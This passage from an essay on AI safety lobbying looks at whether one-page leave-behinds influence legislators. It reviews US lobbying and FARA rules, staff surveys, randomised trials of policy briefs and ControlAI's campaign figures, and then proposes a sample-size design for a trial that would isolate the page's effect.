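Some common asks in AI safety fall outside the definition of direct lobbying. In another of the regulation's examples, asking a member of Congress to write to an agency about proposed regulations doesn't count. A request for a general hearing on extinction risk probably doesn't either, if the page takes no view on a bill. A treaty that needs Senate approval counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating with the other countries. But a request to support a congressional resolution calling for a treaty would be direct lobbying even before negotiations begin.

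These limits apply to the charity's spending, so a constituent who independently prints a page at home does not have to count it.

### Pages on behalf of a foreign organisation

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) adds duties for some people who represent foreign governments, organisations or individuals in the United States. *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), the U.S. Code section on informational materials, applies to agents who must register under the act. If they send out material for the foreign client that is likely to circulate among two or more people, they must file two copies with the Attorney General within 48 hours. The material must also carry a conspicuous statement about its origin, according to FindLaw's text of the section. The Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* also lists a ban on giving such material to Congress without the required statement.

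The act exempts some activities, including certain religious, academic and charitable ones. It also exempts agents of some non-government clients if the agents have registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main US law on lobbyist registration. Using facts from a British group's website is different from acting at the group's direction. An American volunteer whom a foreign organisation pays or instructs to visit Congress should get legal advice before printing anything.

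## Whether leave-behinds change anything

A leave-behind can succeed in three ways: staff may like having it, they may read and use it, and it may change what the legislator does. Surveys give a fair idea of what staff like. Randomised trials give some idea of what staff read, and a few have measured what legislators do. But no published trial appears to compare meetings with and without a one-pager, so the evidence on the one-pager's own effect is indirect.

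### What staff say they like

In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress* (2014), 94 percent of House chiefs of staff approved of one-to-two-page summaries, while only 18 percent approved of documents of five pages or more. Some coverage wrongly attributed the 94 percent to everyone who answered the report's four surveys. Associations Now's *For Congressional Fly-Ins, Think Small* (2012) puts the number of chiefs of staff surveyed at 50. Even in a sample that small, the gap between 94 and 18 percent is too wide to be chance.

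The same survey, from August and September 2012, found much less enthusiasm for the papers that groups actually bring. About one in three of the 49 chiefs of staff who answered agreed that most written materials constituent groups leave at fly-ins and lobby days help the office make policy decisions (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper 2017, *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*). This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned a format rather than the papers offices receive. Fitch and colleagues attribute the low rating partly to long, dense briefs that repeat what is already on the organisation's website.

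In a 2015 survey of about 190 House and Senate staff, 76 percent wanted groups to send materials before meetings more often. In Roll Call's *Do's and Don'ts for Successful Fly-Ins*, Fitch quotes a chief of staff who said the office writes a memo for the member to read before each meeting. A page left at the end of the meeting comes too late for that memo. No newer survey of congressional staff on leave-behinds appears to be public.

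These answers are weak evidence of influence. In the 2015 survey, staff also rated how much ten kinds of contact might sway an undecided legislator. Nine of the ten, including phone calls and visits from lobbyists, scored between 83 and 94 percent, so a high score does little to distinguish one from another. Only form emails scored lower, at 56 percent. Chiefs of staff also take fewer of these meetings than legislative assistants do. And a staffer can honestly call a short summary helpful because it takes a minute to read and file, even if it doesn't affect what the office does.

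### Whether offices read and use documents

The largest trial of one-page briefs suggests that few recipients open them when they come by email from a stranger. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed state legislators in the spring of 2021 about child abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences, with a link to a one-page brief. The first email reached 6,509 legislators. Their offices opened 18.7 percent of the emails, and 3.2 percent clicked through to the brief. Sixteen legislators asked to consult the researcher. The true reading rates may be somewhat higher, since some email systems block the tracking the study used. A link is also easier to ignore than a printed brief from someone who has just visited.

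Purtle and colleagues randomly assigned each state to one of three versions of the material to see which worked best. Legislators received national figures, figures for their own state, or state figures plus an estimate of what child maltreatment cost the state's public services. The version with costs, which mentioned economic impact in the subject line, had the highest opening rate at 22.8 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the national version. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among legislators in the same state. The click rate for the brief was about the same in all three groups.

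Survey evidence supports local figures more strongly than trial evidence does. In the congressional foundation's 2015 survey, 91 percent of staff said it was helpful for constituents' messages to explain a bill's effect on the district or state, and only 9 percent said messages frequently did. Yet in Purtle's trial, state figures alone did no better than national ones, and their opening rate was lower, at 14.9 percent. A district example may still help on a page that an advocate hands over in person, but the case for including one rests mostly on what people say they want.

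Two other trials tested the wording of documents by asking readers what they thought. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, invited 7,950 local officials to take a survey that contained one of four briefs on zoning and obesity: a plain summary, a story, a more accessible presentation of risks, or a combination of the story and the risks. No version did significantly better than the others. Of the 331 people who finished, 42 percent said they were likely to use the information, or less than 2 percent of everyone invited. The officials who ignored the invitation may also have been the most likely to ignore a brief.

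Brownson and colleagues (2011) ran a similar comparison with state legislators, legislative staff and executive officials. Each participant received one of four emailed briefs on breast cancer screening, which led with either data or a story and used either state or local figures. The participants then rated qualities such as how clear and attractive the brief was. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review that includes this trial, found only six completed randomised trials after screening more than 10,000 references.

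All three trials tested documents without meetings, and none had a group that received nothing. They can help a writer choose between versions of a page, but they cannot show whether sending any page is better than sending none.

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, did include such a group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they randomly assigned the offices of state legislators on health committees to receive either research summaries (3,034 offices) or nothing (1,016 offices). Over about a year, each office in the first group got up to 75 emails, typically linking to a fact sheet of one or two pages. Each email came from a researcher who offered to answer questions, and each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting request.

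Legislators who received the emails published 24 percent more social media posts that combined COVID-19 with research language, such as references to data or risk factors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 48 percent, so the effect could be quite small. Scott and colleagues estimate that the programme produced 789 extra posts, about one for every four offices over sixteen months. They did not check whether the posts used research accurately, and did not measure votes or bills. Legislators in the two groups shared buildings, committees and sometimes staff, so the control group may have picked up some of the material, which would make the estimate too low.

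This is the best available evidence that sending short documents can change what legislators do in public. But the treatment combined documents with offers of personal contact and repeated both for months, which is much more than leaving one sheet after one visit.

### Whether legislators act differently

The trials that come closest to measuring legislative decisions tested personal contact more than documents. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment, apparently Zelizer's 2018 study in a state legislature, in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 percent of legislators would have supported a bill without a briefing, 16 percent would support it with one. Because the experiment tested a briefing, it provides little evidence about the effect of leave-behind documents.

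*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a later paper that Zelizer co-wrote, reports the opposite result. In four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, it found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions on two public measures of those positions. Here too the treatment was lobbying rather than a document alone. If a lobbyist's expertise does not change a legislator's position, a summary of it probably would not either.

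The source of the information may explain the difference. A legislator has less reason to discount a nonpartisan briefing than the same facts from a lobbyist who wants a particular vote. AI safety groups that ask for a cosponsor are in the lobbyist's position. The null results are also consistent with the subsidy theory, in which lobbying helps allies act on views they already hold. Measuring only legislators' positions could miss that help entirely.

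The main experiment in the US Congress is a trial by Crowley and colleagues (2021) of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches researchers with congressional offices working on child and family policy. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, a study of a Texas version of the programme, reports that the federal model increased the use of research evidence in bills on those subjects. This outcome is closer to lawmaking than a social media post is, but a bill can refer to research without following it.

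The programme combines meetings with documents, and often sends the documents in answer to a request. In an earlier pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and other help, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. Purtle's first email to more than 6,000 legislators produced 16 requests to consult. The comparison favours the pilot, because its offices had a researcher matched to their needs, but it still suggests that offices want documents more when the documents answer a question they have asked.

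### What ControlAI's success rates measure

AI safety advocates have no randomised evidence of their own. Their best figures come from ControlAI's campaign in Britain, which asks parliamentarians to support a statement that cites the extinction warning and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported it.

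A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum assessment co-written by lgonza gives a rate of about 48.5 percent. The two figures have different denominators. García Martínez counted supporters as a share of the lawmakers ControlAI had met. The Forum assessment includes only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting, for example by email.

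The assessment also reports 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Some signatories never had a meeting, so the ratio of the two figures, 78 percent, is not the rate at which meetings led to signatures. If the 48.5 percent rate applied to 160 meetings, they would account for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come by another route.

The rise from a third to almost half does not show that the briefings improved. The later figure covers a longer period, and García Martínez writes that recruiting became easier after 40 to 50 parliamentarians had signed, because existing supporters introduced colleagues, constituents wrote more emails, and taking a public position looked less risky. Some of the increase may also come from the change in method. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the assessment. They disclose a conflict of interest, since the group collaborates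 with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found it.

Neither rate isolates the effect of leave-behinds. Lawmakers in these meetings heard a long explanation, could ask questions and received a direct request, and García Martínez usually had articles to hand over as well. No comparable group had the same conversation but received no documents. The lawmakers had also agreed to meet, which probably made them more receptive than their colleagues. The effect of the meetings themselves is uncertain too, since some lawmakers might have signed after an email.

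The signatures have not yet led to a law. The campaign's most concrete legislative result so far is an amendment that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted with the group's input in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. A lobbying group and an ally worked on the text together, as the subsidy theory would predict.

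### The case for relationships

Many advocates would say that looking for a page's effect misses the point, because relationships and repeated contact persuade legislators and the page only plays a supporting role. García Martínez attributes ControlAI's progress to sustained engagement. He recalls learning from a colleague to accept an MP's offer of coffee even when a meeting was running late, because rushing through the talking points would have made the visitors look like salespeople.

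The Congressional Management Foundation makes a similar argument from its work with Feeding America, a network of food banks. In 2015 and 2016 it gave 44 food bank representatives more than 40 hours of training each, then surveyed the congressional staff they met. Ninety-seven percent called the visitors very prepared, while only 12 percent of staff say that of a typical constituent. About 95 percent considered the visitors a trustworthy source on issues affecting the people they served. But the foundation had no untrained group for comparison, and it measured staff opinions, not decisions. The evidence for relationships therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence for leave-behinds.

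The advocates' reply is still plausible. Sustained contact was part of the programmes that Scott's and Crowley's teams found effective, whereas Purtle's two unsolicited emails got little response. A one-pager could play a modest role in that contact. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians who back a campaign have to explain why in their own words, and that one interrupted a briefing to ask what they could actually do. A good one-pager could help with both problems. If it does, adding one to otherwise identical meetings should make a measurable difference.

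### A trial that would isolate the page

An advocacy group could run such a trial during its ordinary meetings. Every office would get the same conversation, spoken request and thank-you email. Half would also get the one-pager, on paper at the end of the meeting and as an attachment to the email. The other half would get a business card instead.

The advocate should not know in advance which offices will get the page, because that might change how he or she makes the case. Each meeting could have a sealed envelope containing either the page and a card or the card alone, which the advocate would open only after making the ask. If a staffer in the card-only group requested something in writing, the advocate would send it and record the request. The analysis would still include that office in the card-only group, because moving it would mix the effect of the page with the effect of being interested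 enough to request it.

The main outcome could be whether the member cosponsors the bill within 90 days, which is public information. Two weeks after the meeting, someone who does not know which offices got the page could also phone the staffer and ask what the visitors wanted. This would test the page's most basic purpose, which is to help the staffer remember the request.

The number of offices depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

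> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of offices in each group, p₁ is the share that would take the action without the page, and p₂ is the share that would take it with the page. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level. The starting rates below are assumptions, since nobody has published the real ones.

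| Outcome | Without the page | With the page | Offices per group | Total offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosponsors the bill | 10% | 12% | 3,839 | 7,678 |
| Cosponsors the bill | 10% | 15% | 683 | 1,366 |
| Cosponsors the bill | 10% | 20% | 197 | 394 |
| Staffer recalls the ask | 40% | 60% | 95 | 190 |

Congress has 535 voting members, so a trial there could detect an effect on cosponsorship only if the leave-behind roughly doubled the rate, which seems unlikely for a one-page document. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent would take more than 7,383 offices, the number of state legislators in the United States according to Purtle and colleagues.

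The recall test is feasible. According to lgonza's assessment, ControlAI briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. At that pace it would reach 190 offices in about nineteen months, and several groups working together could finish sooner. If staff who received the page remembered the ask no better than staff who didn't, it would be hard to believe that the page affected cosponsorship. Better recall, however, would not prove that the page changes votes.

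Researchers should assign the page by office rather than by state. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states so that legislators in the same chamber would not swap versions, but legislators from the same state behaved alike, with an average correlation of 0.27. With about 130 legislators per state, a standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (129 × 0.27), or about 36, so their 6,509 legislators provided roughly as much information as 180 independent ones. Assigning individual offices avoids most of that loss, but a staffer with the page might show it to a colleague without one. Volunteers who visit several offices should also carry both kinds of envelope, so that a persuasive speaker does not visit only one group.
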